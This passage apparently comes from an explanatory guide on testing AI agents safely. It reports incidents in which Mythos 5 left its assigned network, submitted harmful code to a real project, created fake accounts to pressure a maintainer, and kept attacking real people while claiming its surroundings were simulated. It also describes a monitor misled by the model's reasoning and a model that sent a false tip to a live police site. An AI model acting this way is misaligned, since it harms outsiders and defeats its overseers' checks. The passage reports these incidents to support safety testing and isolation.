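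Anthropic also replayed the run from chosen points with edited evidence. This is like rerunning a failed vaccine delivery with one event changed, except that the model chooses its next steps again each time. In longer replays, another Claude model wrote the replies in place of the real systems, much as GPT-4 did in ToolEmu.

In replays from just before the model committed to its plan, the model noted that the target might be real in about 88% of runs when there were stronger signs of a real system, up from 11%. But it went outside its assigned network in about 45% of runs either way.

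When the model was told explicitly that a connection led to a live computer on the public internet, it did not publish the software by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

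Replays can also show that a good outcome was lucky. Another model stopped attacking after it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. A reader of the original record alone might have concluded that the model reliably stops when it recognises a real target.

These replays began partway through a run, so some of the harmful behaviour may have continued what was already under way. Anthropic therefore also built a full simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear how often they would do the same to a real system.

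The model's explanations can also mislead a failure check. One of Anthropic's AI monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A check based on which computers the agent contacted wouldn't depend on that reasoning.

### Telling the model that its target is real

In July 2026, UK AISI found a separate incident in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9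 of 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm (described in *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, The Indian Express). In some replays, they edited the summary to explain that the target was a real person unrelated to the test, but this did not lower the attack rate. When asked directly, the model often answered that an attack would harm real people, yet it frequently attacked in the same situation.

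The model may have given little weight to harming someone, or it may not have believed the edited summary, since the replay really was a simulation. The replay alone can't rule out the second explanation, and neither can the model's answers. The question may have prompted the model to consider harm it would otherwise have ignored, and a different copy of the model had carried out the attack.

Even so, a model's claim that its target is simulated is a poor excuse for harmful behaviour, because Mythos 5 reasoned the same way about real people in the original incident. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar problems in models from other companies.

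Anthropic's own replays of this incident seem at first to contradict UK AISI's. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when replays began before the attack, Mythos 5 started it in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Mythos 5's rate fell to 13% when researchers added a warning about harm to real people to the model's own notes, Infobae reports. But once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

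The two sets of replays differed in where the warning appeared, and perhaps in how far the attack had progressed. A warning in the model's own notes may work better because the model treats it as a conclusion it has already reached. If so, the replay shows what the model does after accepting that people are real, not whether it would reach that conclusion itself. Starting a replay late can also make a warning look useless when it would have worked earlier. Engineers should try several starting points and report exactly what they changed.

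Newer Claude models attacked less often in UK AISI's replays, but also stated more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. Both explanations could be partly right. UK AISI's caution matters when replays are used to predict real behaviour, because the improvement may disappear in real use if recognition explains most of it.

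### Isolating the test

Both incidents began as tests and reached people who had no part in them. Telling an agent that it has no internet access doesn't isolate it, and neither does trusting it to behave well. UK AISI writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

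Reviewing the records afterwards is not enough, because it can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs and found three incidents, but it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. As a result, the company didn't discover the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August.

An agent can affect outsiders without breaking into anything. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a false tip. The task looked harmless, but the page was live, so the site received the tip. It marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

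The shop's staging copy could cause similar trouble. If it still has the settings for the real email service, one replay could send 100,000 customers an email saying that their accounts have moved. The engineer should replace the email service with one that only records messages, use passwords that work nowhere else, and use a computer that the agent can't control to block outside connections. Before starting the agent, the engineer should try to reach an outside address from inside the test and confirm that the attempt fails.

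Isolating the test makes it less realistic. The replacement email service won't delay or reject messages unless someone programs it to, and an agent may notice that outside services are missing. Imitating the real service's delays and errors can restore some realism without involving real customers. Because the test may still miss problems, the engineer can begin the real migration with a few customers, watch it closely, and keep the old database until someone has compared the addresses.
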